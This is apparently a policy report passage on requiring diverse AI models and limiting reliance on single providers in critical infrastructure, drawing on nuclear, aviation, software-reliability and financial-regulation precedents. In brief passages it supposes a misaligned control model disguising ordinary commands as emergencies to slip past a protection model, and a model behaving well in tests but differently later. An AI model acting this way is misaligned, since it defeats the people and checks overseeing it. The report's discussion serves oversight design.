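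The argument for acting before harm is shown is strongest for merger control. If an authority wrongly blocks a merger between AI developers, the companies can try again in a few years, but if it wrongly allows the merger, the combined company may soon retire one of the two base models and disperse the people who built it. The argument is weaker for structural separation, because a mistaken order could itself eliminate a developer.

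## Requiring different models in critical infrastructure

Competition law can keep AI developers separate, but it cannot make a power company or an airport use models from more than one of them. A diversity mandate would apply to the infrastructure operator, and it could cover systems that check one another's work as well as those that do the same job. Nuclear and aviation engineers have decades of experience with this idea, and researchers have measured how often separately built systems fail together.

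### The rule for nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor's trip system shuts it down in an emergency by inserting control rods into the core, which engineers call a scram. In 1984, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a rule to protect against the trip system failing when a scram is needed. The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires backup equipment that is "diverse" from the trip system.

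In every pressurised water reactor, the backup must start the emergency water supply and stop the turbine. Reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system that cuts power to the control rods. Boiling water reactors need a second way to insert the rods, equipment to stop the recirculating pumps, and a system that can inject a neutron-absorbing boron solution.

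The rule requires the second scram system to differ from the first only between the sensor output and the point where power to the rods is cut. The two systems may therefore read the same sensors, and they move the same rods. These limits make the rule cheaper to follow but leave gaps. For example, a second set of electronics does not help if the rods are stuck. In a 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, the NRC reported that fuel used for longer had begun to distort, and that some rods had gone in slowly or only part of the way.

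The review concluded that the rule had reduced risk and cost less than expected. But it provides little evidence about diversity itself, because no trip system had failed completely since 1984 and the backups had never had to replace one. Automatic scrams also fell from about four per reactor in 1983 to one per reactor every two years after 1997. The NRC estimated that this decline alone cut the risk nearly tenfold.

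Plant owners and the NRC also had to settle what "diverse" meant. Waterford Steam Electric Station's *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988) described the plant's backup systems as diverse "to the extent reasonable and practicable". In 1991, seven years after the rule came out, the NRC told another plant's owner in *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* that even the individual trip units in the backup had to differ from those in the main system. It asked the owner to confirm in writing that the plant complied.

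### What a mandate for AI would have to specify

An AI mandate would need to define the jobs it covers as precisely as the nuclear rule does. A rule covering "electricity" would be too broad, since power companies also use AI to answer customers' letters. The mandate could instead cover jobs in which an AI system acts without a person's approval and a wrong action could cut off an essential service before anyone could intervene.

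*AI in Government* (prue, 2025) proposes that governments demand the most model diversity in national security, the courts and essential infrastructure, and less elsewhere. This is meant to make governments more resilient, including against a small group using AI to seize power.

The mandate would then have to say what must differ:

| What must differ | What this protects against | What the systems may still share |
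|---|---|---|
| Provider | One firm failing, withdrawing its service or sending out a bad update | A base model that both providers license |
| Base model | Faults and unintended goals inherited from one model | Training data and methods |
| Training data | Errors learned from the same material | The operator's instructions |
| Chips and data centre | Hardware faults and local power cuts | Everything in the model itself |
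| Sensors and instructions | False readings and badly written requirements | The base model, unless the rule covers that too |

The base model matters most for protection against misaligned AI, but its origins can be hard to trace. A developer may have adapted an open model, as in the haulage example, or trained its model on another model's outputs. Regulators would need developers to disclose this. Even disclosure may not be enough, because separately developed models may come to process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

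A loosely written mandate could produce two suppliers but no diversity. prue cites as a precedent a Pentagon policy of the 1960s to 1980s, which required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component. This protected the military if one factory closed. But the second factory often made the same design under licence, so any fault in the design would be in both factories' chips. Similarly, if an agency ran one AI model on two companies' clouds, any fault in the model would be present on both.

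Operators can use different models without accepting a worse one. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, according to research summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). However, standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it, so a mandate might have to include funding or a requirement for separate training.

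The rule's scope also matters, because requiring different models within each plant can still leave a whole sector dependent on one model for control. Suppose ten grid operators all use model A to control the grid and model B to check A's commands. Each complies with a plant-by-plant rule, but a fault in A would disable all ten control systems at once. If five operators swapped the two models, the same fault would disable control in five regions and checking in the other five. No operator has much reason to arrange this alone, so a regulator would have to coordinate their choices.

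### A grid operator with two models

Suppose a grid operator uses one AI model to decide how much each power station generates and which lines carry the power. A second model checks each command and can block it. The mandate might say:

- The control model and the protection model must come from different providers and descend from different base models.
- The protection model must take its own readings from the grid and may not see the control model's reasoning.
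- The operator may not update both models in the same week.
- Conventional relays, which disconnect a line when the current is too high, must keep working without either model.

One afternoon, a power line that can safely carry 500 megawatts is carrying 200. The control model misreads a maintenance notice and treats a neighbouring line as back in service, so it orders another 400 megawatts onto the first line. The protection model reads the state of the circuit breakers directly, calculates that the first line would carry 600 megawatts, and blocks the command. The power flows do not change, and an engineer receives both models' calculations. If the engineer does not respond within five minutes, a simple non-AI program follows a pre-approved schedule.

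The opposite mistake is harder to deal with. If the protection model wrongly blocks power that a city needs, it may cause a blackout. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that had a simpler fallback when their programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps with two programs on different processors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the lights red.

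Stopping a train is usually safe, but leaving a power grid in its current state may not be. The mandate would therefore need to set a default for each type of command that the protection model might refuse. When there is time to wait, the refusal should stand. When the grid's frequency is falling fast and the operator has to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, it may be safer to let the command through. A misaligned control model could exploit this exception by presenting ordinary commands as emergency ones, so the protection model would have to use its own measurements to check whether there was an emergency.

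Agreement between the models can also mislead. If they share a fault, both will approve the same bad command, and it will look to the engineer as though the check has worked. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. It also suggests adding different kinds of checks, such as fixed rules and human review.

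*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. This is why the control model's reasoning is hidden from the protection model. The report covers reliability inside one organisation and mostly leaves aside AI systems that deceive people on purpose.

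### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same requirements, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on only one input in a million.

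Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system without discussing it with the others. The program had to read radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It produced 241 results for each case, including intermediate ones.

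The students received 15 worked examples. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

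Let pᵢ be the probability that program i fails on a given case. If the 27 programs fail independently, the chance that none fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), and the chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this is about 127 cases in a million, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The actual number was ten times higher, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

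About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the common mistakes.

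The experiment covered one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assumed independent failures could make a system look much safer than it was. They thought the use of diversity where lives were at stake should wait for more evidence, but they did not conclude that diversity was useless.

### Why separate teams fail together

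*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, explains that programs written by teams that never communicate can still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Of all the programs that teams might write, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ. The probability that two randomly chosen programs fail together is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. Failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

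For example, suppose each program fails on 0.1% of inputs. In one case, every input is equally likely to cause a failure. In the other, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the remaining 1% causes 10% of programs to fail.

| Failures per million inputs | All inputs equally hard | 1% of inputs are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 1 | 100 |
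| Three programs, majority wrong | 3 | 280 |

With hard inputs, voting still reduces failures, but by a factor of less than four instead of more than 300. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, voting makes failure more likely. For example, when 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the two programs may fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. A regulator would therefore do better to seek pairs of models that tend to fail on different inputs than to seek variety for its own sake. A grid operator could, for instance, pair a language model with a model trained on simulations of power flows.

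### The same test with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The new experiment used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

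Using a different tool made surprisingly little difference. Among pairs of programs from the same tool where both failed at least once, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among such pairs from different tools, most of which ran models from different companies, 87 of 158 (55%) did. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

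Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and voting easily removes errors that only one program makes. Voting does not help when two of the three programs share the circle mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

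This experiment tested programs written by AI models, not models making decisions in a power station. But it shows that two systems could satisfy a mandate that only requires different companies and still fail on the same inputs.

### Where aircraft makers gave up separate software

In Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airbus has kept two kinds of flight computer in these aircraft, with different processors and separately written software. In the early 1990s, Boeing planned to have three teams separately write the main flight software for its 777. It abandoned the plan because the teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing's engineers no longer considered the teams independent. Boeing settled on one program, which three different compilers translated for three different processors.

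Boeing's solution protects against faults in a processor or compiler but not against a mistake in the program, so Boeing had to rely on checking the program very thoroughly. Two AI developers working for one grid operator could run into Boeing's problem if both ask the same engineers what an unclear instruction means. A mandate could let the developers work from separately written instructions, but if those instructions conflicted, the models would disagree even when both worked as intended.

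Separate software can also create new faults. NASA postponed the first Space Shuttle launch by two days in 1981 because the backup computer, which ran another contractor's software, could not synchronise with the four main ones.

### Microsoft's monopoly and the CrowdStrike failure

Nuclear and aviation rules deal with diversity inside one plant or aircraft. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued for diversity across whole industries. They wrote that because most computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, one flaw could let a virus or worm spread through nearly all of them. They also argued that Microsoft made its products hard to separate in order to keep customers, and that the resulting complexity made the products less secure.

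Geer and colleagues recommended that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government, and that Microsoft make it easier for other companies' products to work with its own. They wanted to improve computer security and saw competition policy as one way to do it. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, giving critics a reason to doubt the report's neutrality.

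On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed many of its customers' Windows computers with an update that made its software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Computers running Apple's system or Linux were unaffected.

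*Into the next generation of digital protection* (Noam, 2025) recounts that Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled more than 5,000 flights over five days, at a cost of $500 million. Other airlines recovered sooner, so Delta's losses also reflect its ability to restore its systems. Noam, an economist concerned with the resilience of AI systems, recommends that organisations use several vendors and spare facilities.

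The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the damage was so great because airlines, hospitals and banks could not work without some of them. An industry-wide limit of 50% would not have applied to CrowdStrike's software. A mandate within each organisation might have helped more, for example by requiring an airline to run its crew scheduling on two sets of servers with different security software. A rule against updating every machine at once might also have helped more.

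### More suppliers, more ways in

Every extra supplier also gives attackers another way in, through its employees, passwords or update system. In 2020 hackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, used its updates to reach its customers, including US government agencies. A grid operator with two AI providers could be attacked this way through either one. A small utility may find it harder to secure two models than one.

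Whether the second model helps depends on what it can do. As in the earlier example of five systems, adding a model raises the risk of a disaster that either model could cause alone but lowers the risk of one that needs both. On the grid, an attacker who wanted to overload a line would have to compromise both models and would still have to get past the relays. But an attacker who only wanted a blackout could compromise the protection model and block every command.

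This objection is therefore strongest against mandates that let each model act freely. It is weaker if the second model can only refuse commands, though engineers would then need a quick way to overrule it.

### Testing whether two models are different enough

A regulator could start by asking for each model's ancestry and a signed statement like the one the NRC requested in 1991. This would not be enough, because the names of providers and model families are poor evidence of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a useful audit has to measure how the models behave and check whether those measurements predict the failures that matter.

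For the grid, an auditor could run both models on the same 10,000 simulated emergencies. If the control model failed on 200 and the protection model on 100, they would fail together on about two by chance. Forty joint failures would show a strong correlation. But the regulator should probably limit the number of joint failures instead of the correlation, because the grid is in danger when both models are wrong at once. Under a correlation limit, two poor models that failed on different inputs could pass, while two excellent models that shared a single rare fault could be rejected.

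The tests could make the models more alike. If developers fix every failure in a standard set of tests, the faults that remain may be the ones their models share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. The regulator could keep some tests secret and give each developer different ones, as Knight and Leveson did.

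Testing also cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. A single test installation would have to run for more than 100,000 years to check that two systems fail together less than once in a billion hours. A misaligned model might also behave well in every test and act differently later. Rules about ancestry, separate sensors and limited powers would therefore still matter if two models passed the audit.

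### A cap on correlation in finance

Regulators could instead directly limit the correlation between the signals that AI systems receive. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tentatively suggests a ceiling of 0.5 for systemically important financial institutions, those whose failure could damage the whole financial system. A correlation of 0 means that the systems' signals are independent, and 1 means that they all receive the same one. The paper focuses on market crashes, in which AI trading systems that receive similar signals may all sell at once, and developers then retrain them on the resulting prices.

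In Meng and Chen's theory, the risk multiplier is M = 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is the correlation, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to predictions, and λ′ measures how far trades move prices. A multiplier of 1.52 means losses in a severe crash are 52% larger than without this effect. In their simulations, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08.

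Meng and Chen acknowledge that the result depends on their model, and they are more confident that lower correlation reduces extreme losses than about the size of the reduction. The calculation also changes how many institutions use AI, so lower correlation accounts for only part of the improvement. If only ρ fell, the multiplier would be about 1.17. In another simulation, with 500 institutions trading over about 20 years, the 0.5 ceiling helped only modestly. A limit on how far institutions could rely on AI instead of human judgement worked better, cutting volatility by 26%.

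A single number may also be the wrong thing to regulate. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. Two trading systems could behave differently on ordinary days and still make the same mistake in a crisis. A regulator enforcing the cap would have to measure correlation under stress, where data is scarcest.

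### Whether any regulator requires it

As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have adopted a true diversity mandate for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems may use backups to make those systems robust, but the backups don't have to run on a different model. British financial regulators have warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) predicts that they will address this through the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets them supervise important suppliers directly. A bank could comply with that regime while running every AI system on one model.

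Governments could also encourage diversity without requiring it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes that they monitor how similar models are becoming and subsidise those trained on less common data. The main purpose of this proposal is to stop future models from learning from an ever narrower range of material. Subsidies would give a grid operator more models to choose from, but the operator could still use the same model for both control and protection.

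The nuclear rule may come closest to a mandate, because it applies regardless of the technology used. If a US reactor ran its trip system on an AI model, 10 CFR 50.62 would still require a diverse backup. But the rule has no test for when two AI models count as diverse, so the NRC would have to decide whether a model from a different provider was enough.

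## Limiting reliance on any one AI provider

A regulator that suspects a widely used AI model is misaligned can switch the model off only if hospitals, banks and power companies can operate without it. Concentration limits could preserve that option by restricting how much work depends on one provider. They can cover a whole sector, unlike the nuclear rule, which applies to each plant.

Financial regulators have gone furthest with such rules. They aim to keep payments and markets working when a supplier fails, not to prevent an AI takeover, but an AI regulator could copy much of what they have built. The table lists four instruments, starting with the weakest.

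| Instrument | Who measures what | What the customer or provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Customers list their suppliers, and a regulator combines the lists | Customers keep the list accurate but may depend on anyone |
| Exit plans and portability | Customers time how long it takes to change provider | Customers keep a tested plan, and providers return data and help with the move |
| Surcharge | A regulator scores each provider's importance | The provider holds or pays for more reserves as its score rises |
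| Hard cap | A regulator measures each provider's share | The provider turns business away, or customers move it elsewhere |

### Finding out who depends on whom

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Each company must keep a register of its information technology contracts. Before signing a new contract for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier for other things, but it may sign even if both are true.

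The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use these registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many companies at once, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities markets authority among the three.

AI can be hard to find in such a register. A bank might buy fraud detection from a software company whose product uses an Anthropic model running on Amazon's cloud. DORA makes banks trace important subcontractors, but the register lists only the companies, so a register for AI safety would also need to record the base model and its version. A regulator that learned of a fault in a model could then look up every critical function that used it.

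The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned in a 2024 report that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile. In 2025 it suggested indicators that regulators could track, including how critical an AI service is and how easily a company could replace it. It also found that most regulators had only begun to monitor this reliance and lacked comparable data. The FSB can only make recommendations, so national regulators would have to write any binding rules based on the indicators.

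Market figures are a poor measure of reliance on AI providers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of the language models that businesses used through programming interfaces in late 2025. That market is very concentrated, but the estimate doesn't distinguish a model that drafts advertisements from one that approves payments.

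Outside finance, *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the US president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, partly so that the government can map what depends on it. ARI's main concern here is national security, but it also warns about shared faults inherited from base models.

### Which providers regulators oversee

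In November 2025 the EU authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The authorities can examine how these suppliers manage risk, report incidents and use subcontractors, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) describes. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, which is the closest of these powers to what an AI regulator would want over a suspect model.

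Britain's Critical Third Parties regime works in a similar way. After a financial regulator recommends a supplier, the supplier has three months to respond. The Treasury then decides within another three months whether to designate it, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

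The Treasury designated units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the first four critical third parties in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

As of early December 2026, neither list included a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell both AI models and cloud computing. But British oversight covers only the services that are systemic for finance, so designating a cloud business does not automatically bring its models under supervision.

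Financial regulators may soon oversee AI companies. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria and were interested in joining, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that as banks use more AI, the government may need to designate AI companies as critical third parties, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

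The AI companies' interest in designation suggests that it could be good for business. If banks treat it as a mark of quality, supervision might even help the largest providers grow. Neither regime limits a supplier's size or removes dependence on it, but both can make that dependence less dangerous, mainly by reducing outages.

### Exit plans and portability

DORA requires financial companies to write protections into their contracts, including rights to end the contract, get data back and inspect the supplier, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). For critical or important functions, companies must also have an exit plan and test it. In July 2026 the EU authorities told financial companies to manage the risks of frontier AI more carefully, but this put no new legal duties on AI providers.

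Moving data is the easy part of changing AI providers. A company that has trained a model further on its own documents cannot transfer the result to a different base model, so it has to repeat the training. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Marciniak points out that customers also adapt their workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's products.

A realistic test would therefore have a second provider do real work. The grid operator in the earlier example could send 5% of its routine decisions to that provider all year, then all of them for a weekend. The regulator would look at how long the full switch took and how many commands engineers had to correct.

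Supplier failures are common enough to justify such tests. EU financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Even the longer outages tend to end quickly. A Google Cloud failure in October 2026 lasted hours and a Microsoft outage in November lasted a day, according to Reuters. A bank can often wait for the service to return, but a regulator investigating a misaligned model might need to keep that model offline for weeks.

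### Two interruptions in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way around one of its cybersecurity safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for selected cybersecurity partners that has fewer safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, but the source for this is *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* from The Geek, a minor technology site.

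The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. It had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused legitimate programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations. Anthropic also agreed to help develop an industry framework for handling serious safety problems without shutting products down completely, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*.

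Customers could buy Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, but this didn't help them because the order applied to the model itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by InfoCom, also concluded that using several clouds didn't help. Companies needed access to a different model, but they could stay with Anthropic because the order didn't cover its older models. An order against Anthropic as a whole would have been much harder to cope with.

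The timing also made the suspension easier, since few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. If it had been running hospitals and power grids for two years, the government might have hesitated to suspend it over one suspected flaw, and a misaligned model would benefit from that hesitation.

The other interruption was a business decision. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after the AI coding tool was bought by SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the rival Grok models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice. Cursor had long offered models from several developers, so it stood to lose one supplier rather than its whole service.

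An exit plan that takes two months would be fast enough for a notice like Cursor's but too slow in a case like Fable 5's. Regulators could require long notice for commercial decisions, but not for emergencies, because a dangerous model may have to be shut down immediately. For critical work, the customer's plan has to allow for no notice.

### The spare-capacity problem

Changing provider also requires the other providers to have enough computing power to take on the extra work. Suppose four providers do 40, 30, 20 and 10% of critical AI work, and the largest stops. The other three were doing 60% of the work and now have to do all of it, so they must expand by 100/60 − 1, or 67%, at once. In general, if a provider with share *s* stops, the rest must expand by *s*/(1 − *s*).

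Whether the reserve is enough depends on who holds it. If the three smaller providers each keep spare capacity equal to 67% of their normal load, they can handle 50, 33 and 17 units, which is enough if the largest provider fails. But if the provider with 50 units of capacity fails instead, the other three can handle only 90 of the 100 units needed. The same 40 spare units would cover the loss of any one provider if each of the three smaller ones could handle 33 units. The smallest provider would then need more than three times the capacity it normally uses, and it has no commercial reason to build that.

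A reserve on this scale would be expensive. A one-gigawatt AI data centre, including chips, costs roughly $35 to $60 billion, according to industry estimates from 2025. If critical AI work needed one gigawatt, a 40% reserve would cost $14 to $24 billion to build. If the chips last five years, that is about $3 to $5 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest.

The reserve can stay in use until it is needed, because AI developers use many of their chips for research and training, which they can interrupt. Electricity companies have similar arrangements with factories that pay less for power in return for agreeing to be cut off in an emergency. A regulator could require developers to free a certain number of chips within an hour.

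Giving critical customers priority would help even more. Suppose the four shares now describe all AI work, and a quarter of each provider's work is critical. If the largest provider fails, the others must take over 10 units of critical work. They normally do 45 units of ordinary work, so they could make room by pausing 22% of it, without new chips.

The severity of the shortage also depends on what has failed. If hackers disable a provider's data centres, its computing power is lost, but if a regulator withdraws one of its models, the chips could still run another, provided the companies had agreed on licences and tested the software beforehand.

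Customers would probably bear most of the cost of reserve capacity through higher prices. Hospitals and power companies could pay a fee to reserve it, or governments could pay, as they do for vaccine stockpiles. Charging the largest provider also makes good sense, because its size determines how much reserve the others need.

### Surcharges that rise with importance

Banks already face stricter rules if they are large and hard to replace. After the 2008 financial crisis, the FSB and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, created these rules for banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Regulators score each bank on five equally weighted categories: its size, its links to other financial companies, how hard its services are to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. A bank that accounts for 2% of the large-bank total in every category scores 200.

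| Score | Bucket | Extra capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 5 (empty) | 3.5% |

Capital here means shareholders' money that can absorb losses, measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $10 billion of capital if it moved from the fourth bucket to the fifth. The Basel Committee keeps the fifth bucket empty to deter banks from growing into it. If a bank entered it, the committee would add a bucket above it with an even higher capital requirement.

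As of the 2025 list, no bank had entered the top bucket, and JPMorgan Chase was in the fourth. This is weak evidence that the deterrent works, since perhaps no bank would have grown that important without it. Economists at the European Central Bank have found that some banks respond to the scores by shrinking certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators take the measurements, and then expanding them again.

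Chin and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to AI, with obligations that increase as a company becomes more important to society. They want to preserve people's ability to set and achieve goals, which they think AI could undermine through ordinary failures as well as a takeover. They also propose helping new AI companies with infrastructure and funding. They do not say how to score an AI company or what the obligations should be.

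Copying the capital requirement would not achieve much, because a bank's capital can cover its losses, but money held by a failed AI provider does not keep a power grid running. The surcharge could be in computing power instead. For example, a provider doing 20 to 30% of critical work might have to fund enough reserve computing power to handle a tenth of that work. The reserve could rise to a quarter for a provider with 30 to 40%, and to three fifths above 40%. A provider that grew from 39 to 41% would then have to fund a reserve for about 25% of all critical work instead of 10%, which gives it a strong reason to stay below 40%.

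Like the concentration index, the score would miss licensed copies of a model unless the regulator counted every product built on it.

### Hard caps

A provider cannot pay to exceed a cap. A lower cap requires more providers in the market and reduces the capacity the others must replace if one fails.

| Largest share allowed | Fewest providers needed | Expansion needed if the largest fails |
|---|---|---|
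| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 40% | 3 | 67% |
| 30% | 4 | 43% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% |

Legislators have usually avoided caps this strict. DORA's preamble rejects rigid limits on dependence because they could hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. US law stops a bank from making acquisitions that would give it more than 10% of the country's deposits, but the bank may exceed 10% by attracting customers. A similar rule for AI, like merger law, would not limit a provider that grew by attracting customers.

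India has tried a stricter cap. In 2020 the organisation that runs its main mobile payments network announced that no app could handle more than 30% of payments. An app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, together handled most payments, so enforcing the cap would have turned away many people. The organisation postponed the deadline twice, the second time to the end of 2026.

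The Indian case suggests that regulators should set a cap before any provider exceeds it. They would also have to choose how to measure reliance. Revenue would understate reliance on a cheap model, and the amount of text produced would overstate reliance on a verbose one. Counting critical tasks, weighted by the harm an interruption would cause, would suit the cap's purpose better but be easier to dispute.

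A cap can also weaken competition. A provider at its limit cannot take on more customers, so it has reason to raise its prices, and its rivals then have less reason to keep theirs low. A surcharge has this effect too, but it still lets a customer who badly needs the leading model buy it.

### Governments as customers

Governments can spread their own work among providers without passing a law. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone. The following year it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement worth up to $9 billion. In 2025 it signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

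A department with several AI suppliers may still rely on only one for a particular job. It can also become dependent on a platform that the suppliers share. In 2026 the Pentagon gave Palantir's Maven Smart System a status meant to allow its use throughout US military command, according to ARI. Even if Maven could run several companies' models, a fault in Maven could affect every command that used it.

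A stronger purchasing rule would require buyers to pay a second provider to stay ready for each critical job. That provider would need regular work on the job, since a model that nobody has used for a year may not work with the current software. These contracts could also give smaller developers a steady income, which might help them keep training their own base models.

### The risk of worse or less safe models

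Any limit strong enough to matter will push some customers away from the model they prefer, and the alternative may be worse. Suppose the leading provider's model makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 jobs, and its rivals' models do so in three. If a cap cuts the leader's share of jobs from 40% to 30%, the average serious error rate rises from 2.2 to 2.4 per 1,000 jobs, or about 9%, but the share of work that could stop if the leader failed falls by a quarter.

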